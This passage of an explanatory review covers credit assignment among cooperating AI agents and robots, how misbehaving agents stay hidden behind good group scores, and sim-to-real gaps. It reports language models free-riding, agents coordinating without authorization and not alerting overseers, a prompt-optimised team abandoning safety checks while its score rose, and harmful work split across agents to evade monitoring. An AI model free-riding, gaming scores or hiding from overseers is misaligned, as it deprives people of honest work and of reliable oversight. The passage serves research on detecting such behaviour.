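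A critic can also assign credit to agents that are no longer active when the reward arrives. For example, a robot may drain its battery holding a door open so that its teammates can finish the job later. Earlier methods kept such an agent in the calculation as a placeholder until the end of the run. Cohen and colleagues found that placeholders slow learning and built a version of COMA whose critic handles a changing number of agents.

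The credit depends on the critic's predictions for actions the agent did not take. The critic never observes what those actions would have led to at that moment, and the number of possible combinations is enormous, at about 26 billion for eight agents with 20 actions each. For years researchers judged critics by how well they predicted the team's reward or by how well the trained agents performed, but neither test checks whether the credit is accurate.

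### A wildfire that can be replayed

Moghaddasi tested this directly, using a simulated wildfire called FLARE. The fire starts at a random place on a 64-by-64 grid and spreads partly by chance. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 combinations of a move and a firefighting method. The burn score is the time each cell spends burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

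FLARE can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and run it again with different actions. To calculate a difference reward, it replays one step without the agent's firefighting but with the same random events. The reward is the burning that the agent prevented in that step. An agent that treats the same cells in the same way as a teammate gets no reward, like A and B at site 1.

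Reusing the same random events in each replay is essential. In a test on 32 saved moments, drawing fresh random events for each replay made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. It also gave negative credit in 47% of cases, even though fighting the fire can never increase burning in this simulator.

Moghaddasi trained agents eight times with each of four kinds of feedback and tested them on 30 new fires. The learning algorithm stayed the same except for changes that COMA-style credit required. An agent received the local reward for every cell it treated on or beside the fire. The table shows the average of the middle half of the eight runs. The last column comes from a version in which ground crews had to carry their own water and could start firebreaks from burned ground.

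| Feedback | Burn score | Burn score under changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| COMA-style credit | 27.0% | – |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

Difference rewards beat each of the other methods in all eight paired comparisons under the original rules. The local reward helped less because it credited two agents for treating the same cell and credited work near the fire that saved nothing. Rewarding visible effort, as an overseer might be tempted to do, achieved about a third of the gain here.

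The poor result for COMA-style credit is harder to interpret. In four of the eight runs, the agents got stuck repeating choices that training could no longer change. But after Moghaddasi removed the cause, the method still did no better than the shared reward, and two other repairs didn't help either.

Moghaddasi then examined four critics from runs that had not become stuck. The predictions of all four explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's reward. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying each action to the end of the fire. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases examined for each critic, all 20 actions led to the same result in every replay, yet the critic still gave some of them more credit than others. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained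 critics.

These findings are compatible because the fire's random spread changes the team's reward far more than one agent's action does. A critic can predict the reward well by tracking the fire, but an agent's credit is a small difference between two large predictions, and the critic's small errors are larger than the effect of any single agent.

For one critic, even 256 replays of each action were too few to rank an agent's actions reliably, so the study shows how large the credit should be but not which action should get the most. The difference rewards used in training also counted effects only one step ahead, so a firebreak that stopped the fire ten steps later earned no reward for stopping it. These rewards still helped, but counting effects over more steps might lead to different tactics.

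### Replaying a conversation

For a team of language-model agents, returning to an earlier moment may only require restoring a text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) build on this in *The Trace Is the State*. If everything that later agents read is in a written record, an experimenter can go back to any point, replace one message and let the rest of the team continue from there. Their method, C3, works in four steps:

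1. Run the team and record everything the agents write.
2. At the message in question, have the same agent write several alternatives from the same starting text.
3. Let the other agents finish the task after each alternative, several times over, and score the results.
4. Credit each alternative with its average score minus the average for the other alternatives.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and another wrote the solution. C3 sampled two plans per problem and four solutions per plan. If three of the four solutions to plan 1 are correct and one of the four to plan 2 is, plan 1 gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and plan 2 gets −0.5. C3 also compares each solution with the average of the other three for the same plan. Under plan 1, each correct solution gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1.

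Trained with C3, the pair solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. The same model solved 74.5% when each run's score went to both agents, and 69.3% with a learned critic. All three methods used eight runs per problem. On GSM8K, an easier test, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%.

Chen and colleagues also compared credits with a reference based on 16 continuations of each alternative. C3's ranking, based on four continuations, correlated with the reference at 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. Two separate references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the best score possible. The critic's weakness matches the wildfire result, which came from a very different setting.

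C3 is less reliable for long chains of agents. The researchers tested its consistency by splitting its continuations into halves and comparing how each half ranked a workflow's first message. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the result, so the differences between messages were small compared with the noise. The method remains correct on average, but a trainer would need many more runs to get a useful ranking. A fixed budget makes this harder, since eight runs spread over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each.

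C3 also needs the text to include all tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next, unless the system can sample them again. If an agent has changed a live website or emailed a customer, restoring the text doesn't undo those actions, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for such cases.

### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO, a method that actually leaves an agent out. A Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Solver then also answers without seeing the Thinker's text, and the Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the Solver's solo answer. A Thinker that adds nothing gets no credit, which removes the incentive to free-ride. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward combines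 the joint and solo results.

With one of the two training algorithms, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On a set of competition problems, one model scored 52.5% with CCPO and 42.5% with the shared reward, while another scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be luck. CCPO also used extra scoring that the shared reward didn't need.

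Leaving an agent out can also distort the comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that without the Thinker, the Solver reads input of a kind it would never normally see. The credit therefore measures the value of having the Thinker at all, whereas training requires comparing this message with others the Thinker might have written. The distortion shifts the credit for all the Thinker's possible messages by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. But it can mislead an overseer who compares different agents' credits, and extra runs don't reduce the distortion.

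Li and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. A check of the final answer still decides whether the reward is positive or negative, and the ratings only adjust it slightly. This method did about as well as CCPO in some tests. They acknowledge that such ratings can be noisy or exploited, and an overseer worried about misbehaviour would have little reason to trust the ratings.

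### Estimating credit from past runs

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) is designed for teams that act in a fixed order, and it needs no extra scoring. It sorts each agent's possible outputs into a few categories, then uses regression to estimate how much each category adds to the team's score. If runs in which the planner writes a certain kind of plan tend to score 0.2 higher, after allowing for what the other agents did, that kind of plan gets about 0.2 more credit. COSAC then samples how later agents would react to different plans, and uses the fitted estimates instead of new scores to credit the planner for those effects.

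Credit estimates could be checked directly in a simulated choice game with known rewards. For teams of 16, COSAC's average squared error in estimating credit was about 30 times smaller than that of the shared score. The effect on learning was much smaller. Deshmukh and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward over the whole of training. The shared score did slightly better than COSAC with two agents (0.116 against 0.125) but worse with ten (0.125 against 0.102). Its regret rose only slightly between two agents and ten, so its noise only modestly hindered learning at these sizes.

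With language models, COSAC cut regret by 17% when four agents had to agree on the right answers to science questions. It cut regret by 61% when a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer wrote short programs together, but that figure falls to 24% if one of the ten programming tasks is left out. In 22 of the 30 paired runs, the COSAC team and the shared-score team ended with the same reward, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

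C3 did badly in these tests. In the choice game with two agents, its regret was 0.244, about twice that of the shared score. This is probably because Deshmukh and colleagues treated its replays as extra scoring, which left fewer training updates within the same budget. Chen and colleagues arranged their replays so that each one also served as a training run. Replays are therefore more worthwhile when the same runs can train several agents or when scoring takes few resources.

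COSAC's basic version assumes that the group score is the sum of the agents' separate contributions. Suppose two agents score 1 if both pick even numbers or both pick odd ones, and −1 otherwise. Neither agent's choice is good or bad by itself, so separate estimates for each agent miss the pattern. Adding a term for every pair of choices raised the share of variation the regression explained from 18% to 64%. But a team of 100 has 4,950 pairs of agents, each with many combinations of choices, and the score may also depend on three or more agents acting together.

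### How Moonshot trains an agent swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trains its Kimi models to run what it calls agent swarms. An orchestrator splits up a task, creates subagents and combines their reports. The orchestrator is a central controller, so these groups aren't swarms in the sense used in robotics.

Moonshot avoided dividing the score among the agents by training only the orchestrator, according to its report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The subagents were earlier versions of the model that stayed fixed during training, and Moonshot treated their reports as part of the orchestrator's environment, like the results of a web search. The report cites unstable training and ambiguous credit as reasons, since whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which subagents did their jobs.

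The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

*r* = λ₁ *r*(parallel) + λ₂ *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. But that term alone would encourage it to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the finish term rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result was rewarded.

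The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists credit for each subagent among Kimi's methods, but Moonshot's own account doesn't support this. The finish term depends on the subagents' work, but the reward goes to the orchestrator and isn't used to train the subagents.

In broad web searches, the trained group scored 79.0% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times as fast. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* states that the later K2.6 model uses the same training method with up to 300 subagents. Freezing the subagents evidently works at that scale. However, training doesn't correct a frozen subagent's bad habits, so the orchestrator can only learn to work around them.

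*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) proposes training the orchestrator and subagents from the same runs. A judge, used only during training, assesses how much each subagent's report contributed. A useful report can then earn credit even if the final answer is wrong, and a misleading one can lose credit even if the orchestrator corrects the mistake. When the judge can't determine a report's contribution, the subagent learns from the group's result as before. This is closer to how a manager would divide the credit, but it depends on the judge's assessments being accurate.

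### What a credit method needs besides the score

Assigning credit means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the group score measures only what happened. In the site example, anyone who knows where the agents stood can make this comparison just by recounting the sites without A. FLARE had to restore a whole simulated fire, including its random events. C3 and CCPO need a team they can run again, and COSAC needs records of what each agent did in many scored runs. A critic or a judge estimates what would have happened, and the estimate may be wrong.

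More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Moghaddasi proves that a critic with no limits on its form can fit the results of every action taken and still assign any value to the actions not taken. COSAC's regression has a similar problem. If a planner has written the same kind of plan in every run, the scores contain no information about what a different plan would have achieved.

An overseer with no simulator and no records could still experiment by leaving agents out on some days and comparing the scores. Suppose each of 100 robots delivers an average of 10 items a day, with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the others. The daily total has a standard deviation of 30. Leaving out one robot lowers the average total by 10, and the overseer needs about 72 days with the robot and 72 without it for that drop to be twice its standard error. Counting the robot's own deliveries would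 take only a few days, but it would require watching the robot as well as the outcome, and it would miss any help the robot gave the others.

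## How can misbehaving agents stay hidden behind a good result?

A group can score well while one of its members is idle, broken, misleading the others or doing damage that nobody counts. The table separates four cases, with examples from a team of robots that collects items.

| Case | Example | Effect on the group score |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | A robot that could bring in ten items brings in none | Falls slightly, or not at all if the others make up for it |
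| Fault masked by redundancy | A gripper breaks, and other robots pick up the items left behind | Barely changes while the team has robots to spare |
| Byzantine agent | A robot sends its teammates to places where there are no items | Anything from no change to collapse, depending on how many robots follow it |
| Harm the score does not measure | A robot brings in its ten items but breaks a fence on every trip | Stays the same or even rises |

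The cases can overlap. A robot with a broken sensor sends false information just as a hacked one does, so both count as Byzantine. But the remedies differ, because a broken gripper needs repair, while free-riding can be addressed with incentives.

### One idle agent among a hundred

In the earlier example, 100 robots each deliver 10 items a day on average, so their daily total averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. If one robot stops working, the average drops to 990. One day's total is weak evidence of an idle robot, because it is 990 or lower on 37% of normal days and on 50% of days with one robot idle.

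An overseer can average the totals over many days. To keep false alarms at 5% and have an 80% chance of noticing the idle agent, the overseer needs

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 30 / 10)² ≈ 56 days.

The first constant sets the false-alarm rate, and the second sets the chance of detection. Even then, the overseer can tell only that the total has dropped, not which agent is idle.

The problem shows up almost at once in the agent's own record. A normal agent goes a full day without contributing only about once in 2,300 days. In a group of 100, some agent will have such a day about every three weeks, but two in a row for the same agent would happen by chance only about once in 150 years.

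The number of days needed to detect one idle agent grows in proportion to the size of the group. With 10,000 agents, the overseer would need about 5,600 daily totals. An agent that does half its work is also harder to detect than an idle one, and in the group of 100 it takes about 220 days. But if ten agents in that group were idle, the overseer would probably notice on the first day.

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the overseer knows the normal average exactly and the agents' good and bad days are unrelated. If changing conditions affect all the agents and add a shared standard deviation of 50 to the total, detecting one idle agent takes about 210 days. Comparing agents with their teammates on the same day would remove the shared variation, but this also requires individual records.

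All of this assumes that the misbehaviour lowers the total. If the other 99 agents make up for the missing items, or if the agent does its full share and causes harm elsewhere, the totals can follow the same distribution as when no agent misbehaves. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then raises the alarm 5% of the time, however many totals the overseer collects.

### Why sharing the result invites idleness

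Economists have studied this problem in human teams. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) considers what happens when members would rather avoid effort and only the team's output is visible.

Suppose ten agents produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an agent that makes an effort of *e* loses value equal to *e*²/2. A little more effort adds its full amount to the output and increases the agent's loss by *e* times that amount, so more effort is worthwhile until *e* = 1. If the agents share the output equally, each receives only a tenth of what it adds, so it stops at *e* = 0.1. Output falls from 10 to 1, and output minus the agents' total losses falls from 5 to 0.95.

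Holmstrom's theorem shows that no other way of dividing the output solves this. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose all ten agents work at the efficient level and one reduces its effort by 0.01. This saves it effort worth almost 0.01, so its pay must drop by at least that much to deter it. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must drop by the same amount, or about 0.1 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.01, and a rule that always pays out the whole output can't cut total pay by more than that.

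The remedy is to let an outsider withhold some of the output. For example, the outsider could pay each agent 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. When the others work fully, an agent that does the same gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while one that slacks gets no pay. This makes full effort by everyone a Nash equilibrium. Everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if nine agents do nothing, the tenth would have to spend 50 in effort to earn 0.9.

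This kind of group penalty may not work well for trained agents. Agents that learn by trial and error usually start far below the target, where no action earns a reward, so they face the same bootstrap problem as an evolutionary search.

Chance also weakens the penalty. If the target for the 100 agents is 1,000, a group in which everyone works misses it on half of all days. One idle agent raises this to 63%, which lowers that agent's chance of a bonus by only 13 percentage points. To deter idleness, the bonus would have to be worth nearly eight times as much to the agent as avoiding a day's work. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that the remedy doesn't generally produce efficient effort when agents dislike risk.

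The theory is also limited to agents that choose only how hard to work. A trained agent might also learn to falsify the count. Under a group penalty, all its teammates would benefit from the false count, and none would gain by revealing that it was false.

Holmstrom's theorem assumes that the agents' rewards add up to the group's output. Training rewards don't have to, so designers can give every agent the full group score. Each agent then earns 1 instead of 0.1 per unit of effort, which makes the efficient effort its best choice. The shared score is still noisy, so agents learn from it slowly. The theorem matters more when agents divide something scarce, such as a fixed budget or a customer's fee.

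Anderson warns that rewarding agents for their estimated contributions could also lead them to exaggerate what they did, or to disguise their work so that others can't take the credit.

### Do language models free-ride?

Checking a teammate's work uses time and tokens that a language model could spend on its own task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this trade-off into a game for two agents. Each agent has to make a decision in which one option is secretly unsafe. An agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe and post a warning.

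In one version, a scripted partner ensured that a check always led to success. Success was worth 1 to the pair, and the tested agent received a set share of it. Checking cost the agent 0.45, including a 0.10 fee and the reward it gave up. Checking therefore always benefited the pair, but it benefited the agent only if its share was above 0.45.

Some models followed this boundary closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the boundary and always checked when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra checked in none of 405 decisions just below it and in 404 of 405 just above. Other models often helped even when checking lowered their own payoff. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of all such decisions and Fable 5 in 98%. All of these models understood the payoffs almost perfectly, so the difference comes from how they used that knowledge.

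A model that helped in one setting didn't always help in another. When Fable 5 played the full game without a scripted partner, it checked in only 5.6% of cases at a fee of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any fee.

Generous teammates can also make agents contribute less. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of six agents contributed to a shared pool that had to reach a target. Most models contributed less as the number of generous Grok 4.20 agents rose from one to five. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so mainly by stopping once the pool was full, which does no harm. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start, while Qwen3-235B did not reduce its contributions as Grok agents were added. An overseer who saw only that the pool had reached its target would not know that the Grok agents had contributed most of it.

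Older models show the same tendency. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), o1-mini contributed 10 tokens in the first round of a game without penalties. By the second round, it had reasoned that the best strategy for personal gain was "to free-ride".

Each agent in these games has its own payoff, which agents in ordinary work may not have. The games show that language models can free-ride, and that some do so very precisely, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed teams.

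A drop in output per agent isn't evidence of free-riding. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted the curve *R*(*N*) = *N*^(*t*−1) to efficiency per member in groups of size *N*. For language models debating a question, *t* was at most 0.13, so each agent in a group of ten would be less than 14% as productive as an agent working alone. In three datasets on human groups, *t* was between 0.49 and 0.90, so the equivalent figure would be 31% to 79%. The study explicitly does not call this social loafing. The models' answers were highly correlated, so an extra agent mostly repeated what the others had contributed, however hard it worked.

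### Broken robots that the group carries

Swarm designers often include more robots than the task needs so that the swarm can tolerate a few failures. This redundancy also makes failures harder to see.

Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, simulated robots that estimated how much of a floor was black. Every robot had a faulty sensor, and in the worst groups each reading was correct only 52.5% of the time. Even then, groups of 100 typically came within 5 percentage points of the true figure, because the robots corrected for their known error rates and pooled their estimates. Someone who saw only the final estimates could easily conclude that the sensors worked well.

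Other tasks are much less forgiving. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, had ten e-pucks move together towards an infrared beacon. A robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade. This difference made the group drift towards the beacon, but only if at least five robots were working.

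The researchers then disabled robots on purpose. A robot that failed completely was just an obstacle, and the others soon left it behind. A robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked held the swarm back far more, because its neighbours continued to treat it as a member and tried to stay close. The table shows the average time the swarm took to get away.

| Failure | Time to leave the failed robots behind |
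|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors | 1,279 s in six of ten runs; the swarm broke down in the other four |

With one failure of either kind, the swarm always got away. An overseer who recorded only that outcome would see a perfect score. Travel times would help, but they varied so much that the overseer would need roughly 50 runs to detect one dead robot. Some healthy robots also got stuck beside the broken ones, as many as three when two robots had failed.

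Adding robots doesn't solve the problem. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that the time a swarm needs to escape a partly failed robot grows in proportion to its size, at about 88 seconds per member, because larger swarms are wider and move more slowly. A swarm of 40 would need about 59 minutes. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, between four and five of the 40 will fail in that time. They assumed that a swarm can cope with failures in at most 10% of its members, or four of the 40, so the swarm has only about an even chance of escaping.

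The 10% limit comes from tests with ten robots and may not hold for larger swarms. More reliable robots would help either way, since tripling the average time to failure raises the size of the largest swarm with a 90% chance of success from 20 robots to 70.

Many faults also develop gradually, so a robot may spend a long time in the troublesome state between working normally and failing completely. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes servicing robots before a developing fault hinders the swarm. In almost all its tests, this worked at least as well as reacting after a failure.

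### How a stubborn minority changes a decision

A Byzantine robot can harm more than its own share of the work because other robots act on what it sends. Misleading signals can evolve without anyone intending them, or an attacker can send them deliberately.

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) studies swarms that have to agree on the better of two options. In the simplest method, each robot broadcasts its opinion for longer if it rates its option more highly, and regularly copies the opinion of a random neighbour. The better option gradually wins because robots hear about it more often.

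A small example shows how fragile this can be. Suppose supporters of the better option, A, broadcast for ten seconds and supporters of B for nine. Stubborn robots that never change their minds supply 5% of all the messages that robots read, always in favour of B. If *a* is the share of ordinary robots that support A, the swarm settles where A's gains from copying equal its losses to the stubborn robots:

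0.95 × 0.1(1 − *a*) / (0.9 + 0.1*a*) = 0.05.

The solution is *a* = 0.5, so the swarm stays evenly split. If the stubborn robots supply 10% of the messages, support for A disappears.

Honeybees choosing a nest site use a different rule, which researchers call *cross-inhibition*. A robot that hears the opposite opinion becomes undecided instead of switching, and only undecided robots adopt a new opinion. In the example with 5% stubborn messages, about 94% of the ordinary robots end up supporting A, as long as A starts with slightly more supporters than B. The drawback is that the swarm settles on B if B starts ahead.

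Zakir and colleagues found that copying often led to deadlock under such influences, while cross-inhibition gave faster and more reliable decisions over a wide range of conditions. Their models closely matched 24 experiments with 50 physical robots. The researchers also showed that stubborn robots, tampered messages and robots that trust their own observations over their neighbours' can all have the same mathematical effect. An overseer who sees only a deadlocked swarm therefore can't tell whether it contains saboteurs, has a hacked radio link or is exploring normally.

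Groups of language models are vulnerable to similar pressure. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested an agent that consulted others before deciding for the group. More adversaries among them made it less accurate, as did longer arguments.

### Making false reports expensive

One defence is to charge robots tokens for influence and refund only those whose reports hold up. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested this in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, with up to 24 real robots that had to agree on the share of white tiles on a floor. The true share was 25%, but up to nine Byzantine robots always reported 0%. With nine of them, a plain average of all reports would be about 16%.

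The robots kept their accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot has a copy of and no robot can change alone. A robot had to spend tokens to send a report. A program on the blockchain compared the report with the swarm's current estimate and paid the robot only if the two were close enough. All robots also received a basic income, at increasingly long intervals, so that everyone could take part at the start. Byzantine robots spent their income on reports that were rejected and soon couldn't afford to send more.

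With nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. The swarm took longer to agree because it had fewer usable reports. In one simulated run, two honest robots earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots because their first reports, based on only a few tiles, were inaccurate.

This defence depends on seeing each robot's reports. An overseer who received only the final estimate could not have run it.

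Blockchains can also be demanding for small robots. Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022) note in *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem* that messages in an earlier blockchain method were 40 times larger than in the classical method. Strobel and colleagues later used a lighter way of agreeing on the record, which used less than 1% of the robots' wireless capacity. Wise and colleagues tried to avoid blockchains by training robots to adjust how much they trusted each opinion, but this did not work significantly better than giving all opinions a fixed weight.

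### Voting robots out

The token economy assumes a fixed membership and a mostly honest swarm at the start. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated a swarm of eight that met neither condition. Half the robots were Byzantine at first, and only honest robots joined later. The program accepted only reports within 10 percentage points of the current estimate. Once the Byzantine robots had pushed the estimate towards 0%, the program rejected the honest newcomers' correct reports, and the swarm never recovered.

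The rule is also public, so an attacker can work around it. "Smart" Byzantine robots reported values 9 points below the current estimate, just inside the rule's limit, and lowered the estimate step by step.

Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote instead. Each robot uses its own private method to draw up a list of suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can't vote until they have contributed a set number of valid reports, either one or ten. The researchers tested both settings in three situations, with ten simulated runs of each:

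- **Byzantine robots already present.** With smart Byzantine robots, the swarm's estimate stayed within 5 points of the truth under both settings, although about a third of the swarm remained Byzantine.
- **An attempted takeover.** Byzantine robots joined a healthy swarm of 12 at intervals, and two more arrived for every robot removed. Their share peaked at 80% with the ten-report wait and at 100% with the one-report wait. With the longer wait, it later fell below a third. With the shorter wait, newcomers voted out the honest robots and stayed in control.
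- **A growing swarm.** Each newcomer had a 50% chance of being Byzantine. With the longer wait, the swarm almost doubled in size and removed nearly all the smart Byzantine robots, but it also expelled many honest ones.

The voters look for robots that send nearly identical reports, which can be a sign of collusion. They wrongly remove some honest robots because these also send similar reports once they agree. No new Byzantine robots joined in the last 15 minutes of each run, which helped the swarm recover from the takeover. A single demonstration of each takeover setting with real robots followed much the same course as the simulations.

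Both defences were also designed for a task in which honest robots should report similar numbers. When agents do different jobs, an agent may send an unusual report just because it has seen something the others haven't.

### A bad cook in a language-model team

Language-model agents can discuss a teammate's behaviour, which could help them catch misconduct that an overseer misses. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this in a version of the video game Overcooked. Four agents had three minutes to make as many soups as possible and could chat with each other as they played. In most of the 720 games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time.

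The bad cook promised one action and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables so that the others had to walk farther. Misplacing ingredients did the most damage and went unnoticed the longest, by about 30 steps. A slow loss of efficiency takes longer to notice than a broken promise, which is visible as soon as the agent acts.

The agents eventually identified the misbehaving teammate in at least 88% of games, whichever way it misbehaved. Naming it often didn't help, because its hidden instructions kept it from changing, so the others had to work around it. They did this best when a single message both named the teammate and explained the problem. Such messages appeared in 61% of games with broken promises but only 31% of games with misplaced ingredients.

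Heo and colleagues also told some teams to be more vigilant and identify who was causing each delay. This helped against the most damaging kind of misbehaviour, but teams with no bad cook served 37.5% fewer soups. If most teams have no bad cook, making every team this vigilant will reduce output far more often than it helps.

### Harm outside the score

When a score leaves out a harm, selecting agents by that score won't remove the harm and may spread it. A robot that breaks a fence on every trip is as likely to be copied as a careful one, and more likely if the route through the fence is shorter. Similarly, Anthropic's sellers judged their own success by profit, which price fixing raised.

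In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents meant to work separately coordinated without authorization. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents involved alerted OpenAI.

A perfect score can also hide the loss of a safety check. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse Spark 1.1's instructions for the checking game, judging them by overall score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which an agent checked for its teammate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents no longer needed to check because the unsafe option in these games always looked the most valuable, and the new instructions relied on this pattern.

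When Malenfant removed the pattern without changing the instructions, success fell to 12.5%. When the option that looked least valuable became the unsafe one, success fell to zero. Malenfant then built a training method that rewards agents for a check based on the difference it makes to the teammate's decision. Agents trained this way kept checking under all three arrangements, although the smaller models often failed to use the warnings.

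Individual records don't always expose unmeasured harm either. Anderson describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces, which the hackers gave to separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring missed the harm at first because it was spread across those pieces.

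## Does a good result in testing hold after deployment?

Overseers often choose a group by its test score, but a high score can mislead them in two ways. The group may do worse after deployment because real conditions differ from the test. It may also keep scoring well without doing what people wanted, because the score doesn't match their goal.

Suppose a simulated swarm brings 100 items a day to a store. If the real robots' wheels slip and they bring in only 40, anyone who counts the items will notice. But if the robots carry the same few items in and out past the counter, the count can stay at 100 both in the simulator and in the real world. A more realistic simulator would reveal the slipping wheels but not the false count.

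### Nine methods on twenty real robots

Designers usually evolve controllers in simulation because evolution needs many trial runs. The difference between the simulation and the world is called the reality gap. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) measured its effect on nine ways of evolving neural networks. One was EvoStick, the simple benchmark. The others were versions of three more advanced algorithms, CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT. NEAT also evolves the network's structure.

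For comparison, the researchers added Chocolate, which builds its controllers from hand-written modules, and a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount. They applied every method to five missions without adjusting it by hand. Each mission used 20 e-puck robots in an arena of about five square metres.

| Mission | Task | Group score |
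|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | Robots on the fuller area, added up over 180 seconds |
| Homing | Gather on a black area across the arena | Robots there after 120 seconds |
| Foraging | Travel between food areas and a nest | Round trips in 180 seconds |
| Shelter | Gather in a shelter with one open side | Robots inside, added up over 180 seconds |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct passages minus wrong ones in 120 seconds |

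Each design method produced ten controllers per mission, using up to 200,000 simulated runs for each controller. That many three-minute runs would take more than a year on real robots. The researchers then loaded the controllers into the e-pucks unchanged and scored the swarms with an overhead camera.

In simulation, all nine neural-network methods clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, the nine methods scored much lower and were only marginally better than the random walk. The small differences between them also disappeared, so their ranking in simulation did not predict which would work best. Chocolate's scores fell much less, and it did significantly better than all nine.

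The real robots bunched together more than the simulated ones, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think the simulator got friction wrong, because simulated robots slid past each other where real ones got stuck. Real robots running the same controller also differ slightly in their sensors and motors. The simulated robots moved in orderly circles, but some of the real robots' paths were squashed and irregular. The friction error and the differences between robots both had larger effects where robots crowded together, so small errors in modelling one robot mattered more in a group.

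### Overfitting to a simulator

The researchers attribute this to *overfitting*, or adapting to details of the training conditions that don't hold elsewhere. For example, if robots score higher by sliding along a simulated wall, an evolutionary algorithm will favour controllers that make them do this, even though real robots get stuck against real walls.

Two results support this explanation. The random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for a controller that had not been optimised in it. Chocolate can only combine a few prepared behaviours, so it has less room to exploit a simulator's peculiarities. Its designers restricted it for this reason.

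Neither result is conclusive. A random walk needs no coordination, so errors in modeling how robots affect each other may hardly change its score. Chocolate differs from a neural network both in how many controllers it can produce and in having modules that people chose and wrote. To test for overfitting directly, researchers need to control the gap between testing and deployment.

### A second simulator in place of reality

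In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari created an artificial reality gap by designing controllers in one simulator and testing them in another. They wanted to challenge the common view that scores fall because reality is more complex than simulation. The second simulator was an altered version of the first and no more complex. They adjusted it by trial and error until it reproduced the pattern seen with real robots.

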